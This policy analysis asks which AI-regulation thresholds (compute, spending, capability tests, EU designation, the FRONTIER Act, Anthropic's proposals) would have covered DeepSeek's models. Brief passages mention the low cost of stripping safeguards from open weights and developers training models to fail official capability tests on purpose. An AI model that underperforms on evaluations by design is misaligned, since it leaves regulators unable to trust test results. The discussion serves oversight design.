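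The chairmen made 12 recommendations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists an American open-weight programme, a standard for tracing where models come from, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and a bar on using them in federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. Another is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* adds that the chairmen wanted developers of American open-weight models to have access to federal computing resources and wanted agencies to use their products.

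Much of this would apply to American companies and agencies, which American law can easily bind. But the chairmen were mainly concerned about dependence on China, and a rule designed to address that can fail to prevent catastrophic misuse. For example, barring power companies from using Chinese models would protect them from hidden flaws in the models, but not from an attacker who used the same models against them.

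### Duties on those who host, sell or deploy the weights

A law that puts duties on intermediaries does not need DeepSeek's cooperation. Truth on the Market argues that companies providing access to models may be able to prevent misuse at the lowest cost, because they can see accounts, payments and patterns of queries. The article is mainly about American labs whose models others copy, but the reasoning extends to an American company that runs V4 Pro for paying customers. SB 53 puts no duties on such a company because it regulates whoever trained the model.

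| Intermediary | Possible duty | How a determined user avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Model-sharing sites | Require a safety assessment before listing a model, and remove copies with weakened safeguards | Download from a foreign site or get the file from someone else |
| Companies that run models for customers | Identify customers, watch for misuse, and check that nobody has altered the weights | Run the weights privately |
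| Companies that build models into products | Disclose the model's origin and test the finished product | Use a renamed or heavily modified version |
| Data centres that rent out chips | Identify customers who run powerful models | Buy the chips or rent them abroad |

Data centres look like the most promising of these, since anyone who runs a large model needs hardware. SB 1047 would have made them check the identity of customers who rented enough computing to train a covered model. Running a model takes much less computing than training one. At one byte per parameter, the 552 billion parameters of V4.1-Flash would fit on a single server with eight 80-gigabyte chips, which rents for $16 an hour at $2 per chip. A rule requiring checks on everyone who rented eight chips would cover many ordinary businesses and university laboratories.

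The EU already has a partial version of these duties. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that builds a model into a product and sells that product in the EU counts as the model's provider if the developer has clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution. If DeepSeek excluded the EU, responsibility for its model would therefore pass to European sellers. This is a good way to handle a foreign developer that refuses to comply, but a small software company may be unable to assess a model it did not train.

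The guidelines are less useful against altered copies. Someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For V4 Pro, that threshold is about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, nearly as much as DeepSeek used to train V3. The House chairmen estimate that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's latest model costs a few thousand dollars. At V3's efficiency and $2 per GPU hour, $5,000 buys about 3 × 10^21 operations, roughly a thousandth of the threshold for V4 Pro.

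These duties would still prevent some casual misuse, but a determined attacker can download the weights once and never deal with a host again. A duty that applies before release avoids this problem, and only the developer can carry it out.

### The Chinese rules that do bind DeepSeek

DeepSeek is already subject to AI regulation in China. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) describe a series of rules that began in 2021. Before offering a generative AI service to the public, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Developers had completed this filing for more than 700 large models by the end of 2025. They must also label AI-generated content and display their filing numbers, and the regulator can fine a company, suspend its service or blacklist it.

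China's 2023 measures on generative AI have no exemption based on revenue or staff. They apply to services for the public in mainland China. Only services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people require assessment and filing, but officials interpret that category broadly. DeepSeek, which had 160 employees in early 2025, had to go through the same process as Alibaba. China's experience shows that a government can require review before deployment without exempting small companies and still have a fast-moving AI industry.

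The Chinese assessment is weaker evidence about the cost of Western safety rules, because it mostly looks for banned political content, discrimination and other unlawful output. A Chinese government framework from September 2025 does discuss weapons and loss of control, but following it is voluntary. The 2023 measures also don't cover a company that only offers its model to people outside mainland China. DeepSeek can satisfy every rule for its Chinese chatbot and release the same weights to the rest of the world without anyone in government having checked whether they could help someone make a biological weapon.

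The Chinese government could close this gap much more easily than California or the EU, since DeepSeek's staff and offices are in China. The House chairmen mention reports that the Chinese government has considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. That would reduce the supply of new open weights, whatever the motive, but Western legislators can't control whether it happens.

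### Would covering small labs only burden the domestic ones?

If DeepSeek is largely out of reach of Western rules, removing a size exemption would mostly affect American and European companies. A startup in San Francisco would have to pay for lawyers and assessments, while its competitor in Hangzhou would not. Customers might switch to the Chinese model, in which case there would be fewer American startups and about as much risk as before. Smalley quotes Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, predicting that companies will "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money.

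A recent episode gives some support to this worry. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two strongest models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The next day Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that anyone could run it, regardless of borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser present the release as a response to the order. Z.ai cannot have trained the model overnight, so the order can have affected only the timing and marketing of the release. The department later reversed the order. Even so, foreign customers had a good reason to prefer weights that no government could withdraw access to.

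But that order removed a product from the market, while SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish documents. If an equally dangerous Chinese model is already available, a ban on release, such as the one in the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, puts the whole cost on the American company and does little for the public. The competitiveness objection is strong in that case. It is weak against a duty to write and publish a safety framework, which costs too little to drive away a frontier developer's customers.

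The objection also assumes that an equally capable foreign model already exists. If an American startup develops one first, a rule that delays its release gives defenders more time to prepare.

DeepSeek is therefore more useful to legislators as evidence of what a company of its size can do than as a company they might regulate. It published most of its methods, and none of them works only in China. A Western company would still need capital, good researchers and a lot of chips. The House chairmen found that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete on both price and performance. The Jerusalem Post lists several American open-weight developers, including Meta and Nvidia, which are enormous, and Thinking Machines, which is a startup.

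The chairmen's own proposal could change that by giving open-weight developers access to federal computing resources, which would help companies train large models before they had much revenue. An American company like DeepSeek, using government chips instead of a hedge fund's, could cross 10^26 operations and have only the basic duties under California's law. Congress could avoid this by requiring a safety framework from every company that accepts the computing resources, without changing any exemption.

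## Thresholds that would have covered DeepSeek, and whom else they would cover

A compute threshold would have covered V3 only if it were below about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. A legislature could set a threshold that low, count more of the work behind a model, measure the developer's spending, test what the model can do, or let a regulator name the model directly. Most of the rules that would have covered DeepSeek would also cover companies that few people want to regulate, and DeepSeek could have avoided some of them without much effort.

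### A lower compute threshold

At least one American proposal set a threshold low enough to cover DeepSeek's V3. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill that classed an AI system as "medium-concern" if its final training run used at least 10^24 operations. V3 used more than three times that. In *RTFB*, his review of the bill, Mowshowitz thought the threshold should have been higher. At V3's efficiency and $2 per GPU hour, a run of 10^24 operations costs about $1.6 million, so the bill would have covered many startups with harmless models.

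Any fixed number also goes out of date. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed for cost, then:

compute needed after t years = compute needed today / 4^t

If the computation needed for a given level of performance falls fourfold a year, performance that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 20 months. DeepSeek's figures for V4 Pro and V4.1-Flash suggest a decline of about sevenfold a year, but they come from one company comparing its own models, so fourfold seems the safer assumption.

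A regulator could lower the threshold at the same rate. EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 operations in December 2023. If the threshold had fallen fourfold a year from then, it would have been 2.5 × 10^24 when DeepSeek released V3, just low enough to cover it. By December 2028, it would be about 10^22. A training run that size costs around $16,000 at V3's efficiency, so a graduate student could have the same duties as Google. A threshold that follows a constant level of capability will cover more people every year, because more people can reach that level. Lowering the threshold this way makes sense only if that level of capability is dangerous in itself.

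Tying the threshold to the largest training run would keep the list short. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* considered a rule that covers any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest. Its median forecast was that 14 to 16 new models a year would qualify through 2028, which a small office could handle. But the rule would probably have missed DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, one of the largest models known at the end of 2024, took about 5 × 10^25 operations to train. A tenth of that is 5 × 10^24, slightly more than V3 and R1 used together. As the leaders' training runs grow, the threshold rises and an efficient follower falls further below it.

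Fixed thresholds would cover far more models. Epoch AI had counted over 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, up from around 20 six months earlier. The forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90 percent range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). The thresholds would cover fewer companies than models, since a large lab can release several such models a year.

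Developers close to a threshold have ways to get under it. Pistillo and Villalobos describe model expansion, in which a developer trains a small model and then enlarges it rather than training a large one from the start. They estimate that this saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute. V4 Pro is probably close enough to the EU threshold that a 20 percent saving would bring it below. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to adjust for such savings, but regulators can do that only if they know how the developer trained the model.

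### Counting all the work behind a model

A legislature could keep the existing thresholds and change what counts towards them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting all the technical work on a model, including preparing data, training discarded versions, and training any "teacher" model whose outputs the developer used for distillation. The count would exclude salaries and hardware purchases. It would also exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, so that this work could not push a company over the threshold. Developers could use reasonable estimates but would have to file an itemised report that auditors could check.

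Casper and colleagues give V3 as an example of undercounting. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of a model from the R1 series and left that model's cost out of the reported $5.6 million. They concluded that the true cost was "much greater". The omitted model now seems unlikely to explain any large gap, because R1's further training cost only about 5 percent as much as V3. DeepSeek finished V3 before R1, so the omitted model must have been an earlier version, but that version would have to have cost many times more than R1's further training to change the total much.

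Discarded experiments matter more. If V3's final run took the same share of research computing as final runs did at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, and DeepSeek's experiments got as many operations per dollar, the total for V3 was between:

3.3 × 10^24 / 0.226 ≈ 1.5 × 10^25 operations

3.3 × 10^24 / 0.096 ≈ 3.4 × 10^25 operations

Both are above the EU threshold and below the American one. The real total may have been lower, because some of the research served other projects and because small experiments often use chips less efficiently. V3 would still have exceeded 10^25 as long as the final run was less than a third of the total. The computing cost would have remained below SB 1047's $100 million threshold.

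Fuller accounting would raise every other company's total too. With those ratios, a threshold of 10^25 for the whole project would cover a company whose final run used 1 × 10^24 to 2.3 × 10^24 operations, costing roughly $1.6 million to $3.7 million. That is close to the Center for AI Policy's threshold. A legislature that wanted to cover the same companies as before would have to raise the threshold four- to tenfold, and V3 would again be exempt unless DeepSeek had done unusually many experiments. The main benefit of the fuller count is that it is harder to game.

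DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on R1's reasoning, is a good test. Casper and colleagues would not count open resources that a developer gets for free from others, because the cost of those resources is often impossible to trace and anyone can already use them. A developer's own open releases would still count if they came out in the previous six months or so.

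| Component | Operations | Cost | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's original training of Llama | About 6.6 × 10^24 | Unknown | No, because Meta gave it away |
| V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $5,576,000 | Yes, because DeepSeek had released it less than a month earlier |
| R1's further training | At most 8 × 10^23 | $294,000 | Yes, because R1 was the teacher |
| Fine-tuning Llama on R1's answers | About 2.1 × 10^21 | About $3,400 | Yes |
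| Total that counts | At most 4.1 × 10^24 | About $5.87 million | |

The total is about 1,700 times the price of the last step and gives a much better idea of what the model's abilities cost to develop. It is still below every threshold in force, at least before the cost of experiments is added. If a startup had downloaded R1 and done the same fine-tuning itself, its total would have been $3,400. That seems right, because R1 was already available to anyone and a slightly weaker copy adds little risk.

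Distilling a closed model is a harder case, because the developer would count what it paid for the model's output but not what the other company spent on training. If DeepSeek had bought 5 billion tokens of output from o1 at OpenAI's price of $60 per million, the purchase would have added $300,000 to its total, however much OpenAI had spent on o1. The distillation clause in New York's original RAISE Act was an attempt to address this problem.

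How a law treats later training also matters a lot for R1. Pistillo and Villalobos recommended that the United States count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute, because they found little gain in general performance below about that level. Assuming normal chip efficiency, R1's further training used 4 to 9 percent as much compute as V3's training, so the rule would not count it. Yet in DeepSeek's tests, that training raised the score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 39.2 percent to 79.8 percent. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed the rule before this kind of reinforcement learning was common, and R1 is a strong reason to count all later training.

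Casper and colleagues also want separate thresholds for cost and compute, with a developer covered if it exceeds either one. A developer can stay under a single threshold by shifting between data written by people, which is expensive but takes no compute, and machine-generated data, which is cheap but takes a lot. SB 1047 covered only models that exceeded both thresholds, which made it easier to avoid, though V3 was far below each.

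A developer could get around the six-month window by waiting. DeepSeek released V4-Flash in April 2026 and an improved version in July, so the compute for the original would have counted towards the July model. If DeepSeek had waited until November to begin work on the improved version, it could have excluded that compute. Few companies would wait that long in such a fast-moving field, but a regulator could lengthen the window for a developer's own models without burdening anyone else.

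### A threshold on yearly research spending

The $1 billion threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan used as an example would not have covered DeepSeek in January 2025. Judging by the estimates of its research computing and payroll, a $50 million threshold probably would have, and a $100 million threshold might have. A $500 million threshold would have covered the company only if chip purchases counted and it had bought nearly all its chips in one year.

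A spending rule can apply before training starts, which is an advantage over the options discussed so far. A company that planned to spend $60 million in 2024 would have had duties under the rule while it was still designing V3, whereas a test of the finished model could apply only after training.

But at $50 million the rule would also cover many of the startups that Andreessen Horowitz wanted to protect. It would cover companies working on driverless cars or drug discovery too, unless the law counted only spending on general-purpose models. Adding a low compute threshold would exempt most of those companies, but startups building language models would still be covered.

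DeepSeek could easily have avoided a rule based on spending. High-Flyer shared staff and chips with DeepSeek, and could have recorded part of the research spending as its own. A law that counts affiliates' spending together addresses this in principle, but a regulator would need to separate High-Flyer's spending on AI research from its spending on trading research. DeepSeek publishes no accounts, so the regulator would have to request them from the company in Hangzhou.

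By late 2026, a $1 billion threshold had become more relevant to DeepSeek. The 160,000 Huawei chips planned for its Inner Mongolia data centre would cost over $1 billion if each costs more than $6,250, though DeepSeek may spread the spending over several years because supply is limited.

### Tests of what a model can do

A well-designed capability test would have covered R1. The Center for AI Policy's bill had a "high-concern" tier for systems with dangerous capabilities or with abilities "at or very near the frontier", and R1 fits the second description. A narrower test with a threshold at the human average on practical virology questions would also have covered R1, which scored well above that average.

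A capability test would have covered DeepSeek too late to affect R1's release. DeepSeek published R1's scores and weights on the same day, and even an outside evaluation as quick as CAISI's of V4 Pro comes after people have downloaded the weights. The test could still have imposed duties on DeepSeek for its next model, which may be the most such a test can do with an open-weight developer.

An early version of SB 1047 partly addressed the problem Ball and Ramakrishnan raised, that developers have an incentive not to test. *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains that a developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" by determining that its model could not cause massive harm and filing its reasons with the state. This gave developers a reason to test, since the results could help free them from the bill's duties. If the starting threshold had been 10^24 operations, DeepSeek would have had to explain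 why R1's virology score was not a concern to claim the exemption.

Startups would also have to run the tests. This need not cost much if the government supplies a standard set, because running a test can be cheap, as it was in UK AISI's network exercise with V4 Pro. Designing good tests and interpreting the results costs much more, and a small firm would have trouble doing either on its own.

A fixed capability threshold covers more developers over time, as a falling compute threshold does, and distillation speeds this up. DeepSeek's distilled 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 70.0 percent on the 2024 AIME, ahead of OpenAI's o1-mini at 63.6. A law covering every model as good at mathematics as o1-mini could have applied to someone who spent about $3,400 on fine-tuning. Such a law could reasonably exempt models that add nothing to what is already freely available, as Casper and colleagues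 do with compute.

A developer could also cheat by training a model to do badly on the official questions. This is risky with an open-weight model, because other people can retrain it and discover what it can really do. A government could make deliberate failure harder by keeping some of its questions secret, as CAISI does.

### Designation under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act combines several of these measures and leaves the decision to the European Commission. The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria:

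- the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the compute used, which the Commission can also infer from cost, time or energy;
- the kinds of input and output, results on benchmarks, and the model's autonomy, adaptability and access to tools;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users, and its number of registered end users.

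R1 scored high on several of these criteria. It had many parameters and a large training dataset, and its benchmark results were close to o1's. Downloads of the weights don't count as registered users, but DeepSeek's popular app would have added some.

To designate a model, the Commission must find that it has "high-impact capabilities" or an equivalent impact. The Act defines those capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, which is a demanding standard to apply to a company that follows the leaders. In January 2025 the Commission could have argued that R1 matched the best models on the market, and DeepSeek could have pointed to o3, whose results OpenAI had already shown. The Commission would have had a much harder case with V4 Pro, which CAISI placed eight months behind the frontier. Designation could therefore plausibly have covered R1,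 which was close to the frontier but used little compute, while the compute threshold would probably have covered V4 Pro.

Even if the Commission had designated R1, DeepSeek would have had until August 2027 to comply, two and a half years after the model's release. The Commission does not appear to have publicly considered designating any DeepSeek model.

DeepSeek also benefits from the Act's exemption for open-source models, which depends on the licence rather than the company's size. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use, and let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. R1, released under the MIT licence, fits these conditions well. DeepSeek also sells access to its models, but that probably doesn't affect the exemption because users can get the same weights for free.

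The exemption removes the duties to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. An open-source developer must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. The summary could be the harder of the two for DeepSeek to provide, since Stanford CRFM found DeepSeek's account of V3's data vague about sources.

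Models with systemic risk lose the exemption. If V4 Pro used more than 10^25 operations when later training is included, DeepSeek had to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it would. It would also have the same evaluation, risk-reduction and security duties as Google. DeepSeek could argue that V4 Pro is an exception that poses no systemic risk despite its compute, and the model's distance from the frontier would support that argument.

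Case-by-case designation generally spares small firms, because the Commission has to single out a model before imposing the heavier duties. But a startup with an unexpectedly good model can't know in advance whether it will face them, and its investors may not like the uncertainty. The Commission also has to keep up with new releases. DeepSeek released a model about every two months after R1, and a new base model would need a new decision. A designated company can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but by then it may have moved on to another model.

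### Light duties for every capable model

All these designs are easier to defend if the duties they impose are light. A law could put a few duties on anyone who trains a model above, say, 10^24 operations, and add heavier ones for companies with more money. SB 53 has two tiers of this kind, but the lower one starts at 10^26, so neither covered V3 or R1.

Suppose the light duties required developers to run a standard set of government tests, publish the results before release and name a contact for the authorities, and that complying cost $50,000 per model. That would add about 3 percent to the cost of a $1.6 million training run. It would have added less than 1 percent to the cost of training V3, and would add about 0.03 percent for a run of 10^26 operations. The smallest developers would notice the expense, but it would hardly affect whether they could stay in business.

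Such a rule could have provided a warning before DeepSeek released R1, and test results on weapons and hacking from the developer, which had full access to the model. It would not have stopped the release. It would also reduce the reward for evasion, because a company gains little by rearranging its training to save $50,000. Companies would still have an incentive to stay just below the upper tier, where the duties get expensive.

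### The federal proposals of 2026

The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, uses tiers, but with high thresholds. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, in June 2026. They and a bipartisan group of colleagues introduced its part on frontier AI as the FRONTIER Act on July 23, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September.

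The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer much as SB 53 does. It measures both revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, including affiliates. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the duties.

| Tier | Conditions | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | Publish each new model's capabilities, restrictions and risk assessments, and report safety incidents |
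| Large frontier developer | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and hire an independent auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Undergo continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

The bottom tier requires more than SB 53's does, because even a small developer has to publish its risk assessments. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model from a frontier developer of any size after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. None of this would have applied to V3, R1 or V4 Pro, which were all trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

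If DeepSeek did cross that number, the FRONTIER Act would treat it as large sooner than California's SB 53 would. Its reported revenue from January 2025 to July 2026 adds up to almost $78 million, so it would have passed the federal bill's $50 million condition by August 1, 2026. It would meet SB 53's $500 million condition in January 2027 at the earliest. The federal bill's test applies every month and covers the previous three years, which removes most of the delay from waiting for a calendar year to end.

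The spending condition is harder to judge. The $1.6 billion in servers estimated by Patel and colleagues would be enough if DeepSeek and High-Flyer had bought most of them for AI development within 36 months. However, the bill counts amounts spent "in interstate or foreign commerce", and one Chinese company's purchases from another may not qualify. The bill's definition of an affiliate also refers only to control through an intermediary. A literal reading could exclude a company that High-Flyer controls directly, though this is probably a drafting mistake.

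Requiring revenue as well as spending recreates the DeepSeek problem among much richer companies. An American lab that had spent $5 billion on AI before it sold anything would have only the bottom tier's duties. This is realistic, since Safe Superintelligence, a lab founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product. At the top tier, a company with DeepSeek's $1 billion run rate could spend all of the roughly $22 billion that DeepSeek has raised and still not qualify, because it would earn only $3 billion of the required $5 billion in 36 months. Congress could fix both cases by requiring either revenue or spending. Obernolte said that the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, but the most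 advanced models do not always come from the largest developers.

The bill's update rule has a similar flaw. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but never lower them. The bill requires the official to set thresholds that cover the developers who present catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, so the official might conclude that the threshold was too high but be unable to lower it.

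In June 2026, Anthropic proposed wider coverage. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic (2026)) recommended rules for developers of models that take more than 10^25 operations, if those developers also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A government agency would review the criteria at least annually. Anthropic said a capability threshold may make sense later, because dangerous models may come to need less compute.

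V3 and R1 were below 10^25, so the framework would not have covered them. V4 Pro probably meets the compute condition, so DeepSeek's status would depend on its 2026 revenue, which could be above or below $500 million, or on its research budget. The spending alternative improves on California's test because it would cover a rich lab with few customers. Counting only revenue from AI also keeps out banks and retailers. It might not keep out High-Flyer's income, because the fund used machine learning to trade and a regulator could argue that its profits came from AI.

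In October, a draft bill based on the framework leaked. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text, last edited on September 29, with a $500 million revenue test. The bill's lower tier covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Because later training counts, V4 Pro would probably have made DeepSeek a frontier developer in April 2026 if the draft had been law. Of these federal proposals, only this one would clearly have a tier for DeepSeek regardless of its revenue or spending. The draft also departs from the American preference for high compute thresholds, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces to Biden's executive order.

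Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, confirmed that the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reprints his statement and criticises it at length. The dispute was mostly about the strength of the rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court before it could block a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said it would revise the language on overriding state laws. A law with ten times the coverage but weaker duties could easily prevent less harm than the FRONTIER Act.

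The investor David Sacks objected that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point that coverage would grow, since a run of 10^25 operations costs about $16 million at V3's efficiency and the price is falling. But "most" is an exaggeration, because the great majority of startups build on other companies' models and never train one from scratch. The burden on the rest would depend on what the rules require of the lower tier.

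### The designs compared

The table assumes that each rule had been in force when DeepSeek released the models. The EU row uses the actual dates.

| Design | V3 and R1 | V4 Pro | Burden on small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 10^26 operations | No | No | Low until computing gets much cheaper |
| Fixed threshold of 10^25 operations | No | Probably, if later training counts | Moderate, since a run costs about $16 million |
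| Fixed threshold of 10^24 operations | Yes | Yes | High, since a run costs about $1.6 million |
| 10^25 in December 2023, falling fourfold a year | Yes, narrowly | Yes | Extreme within a few years |
| One-tenth of the largest run so far | Probably not | Probably not | Low |
| 10^25 operations, counting experiments and teacher models | Probably | Yes | High, with detailed record-keeping |
| $1 billion a year in research spending | No | Uncertain | None |
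| $50 million a year in research spending | Probably | Yes | High for well-funded startups |
| Capability test | R1 yes, but only after release | Depends on the level chosen | Low with standard tests, but reaches cheap distilled models |
| EU designation or compute threshold | R1 possibly, with duties from August 2027 | Probably, by compute | Low but unpredictable |
| Light duties above 10^24, heavier ones by size | Light duties | At least light duties | About 3 percent of a $1.6 million run, if the duties cost $50,000 |
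| FRONTIER Act | No | No | Bottom tier only, and only above 10^26 |
| Anthropic's June framework | No | Depends on revenue and research spending | None |
| Leaked Anthropic draft | No | Probably, in the lower tier | Falls on startups that train above 10^25 |
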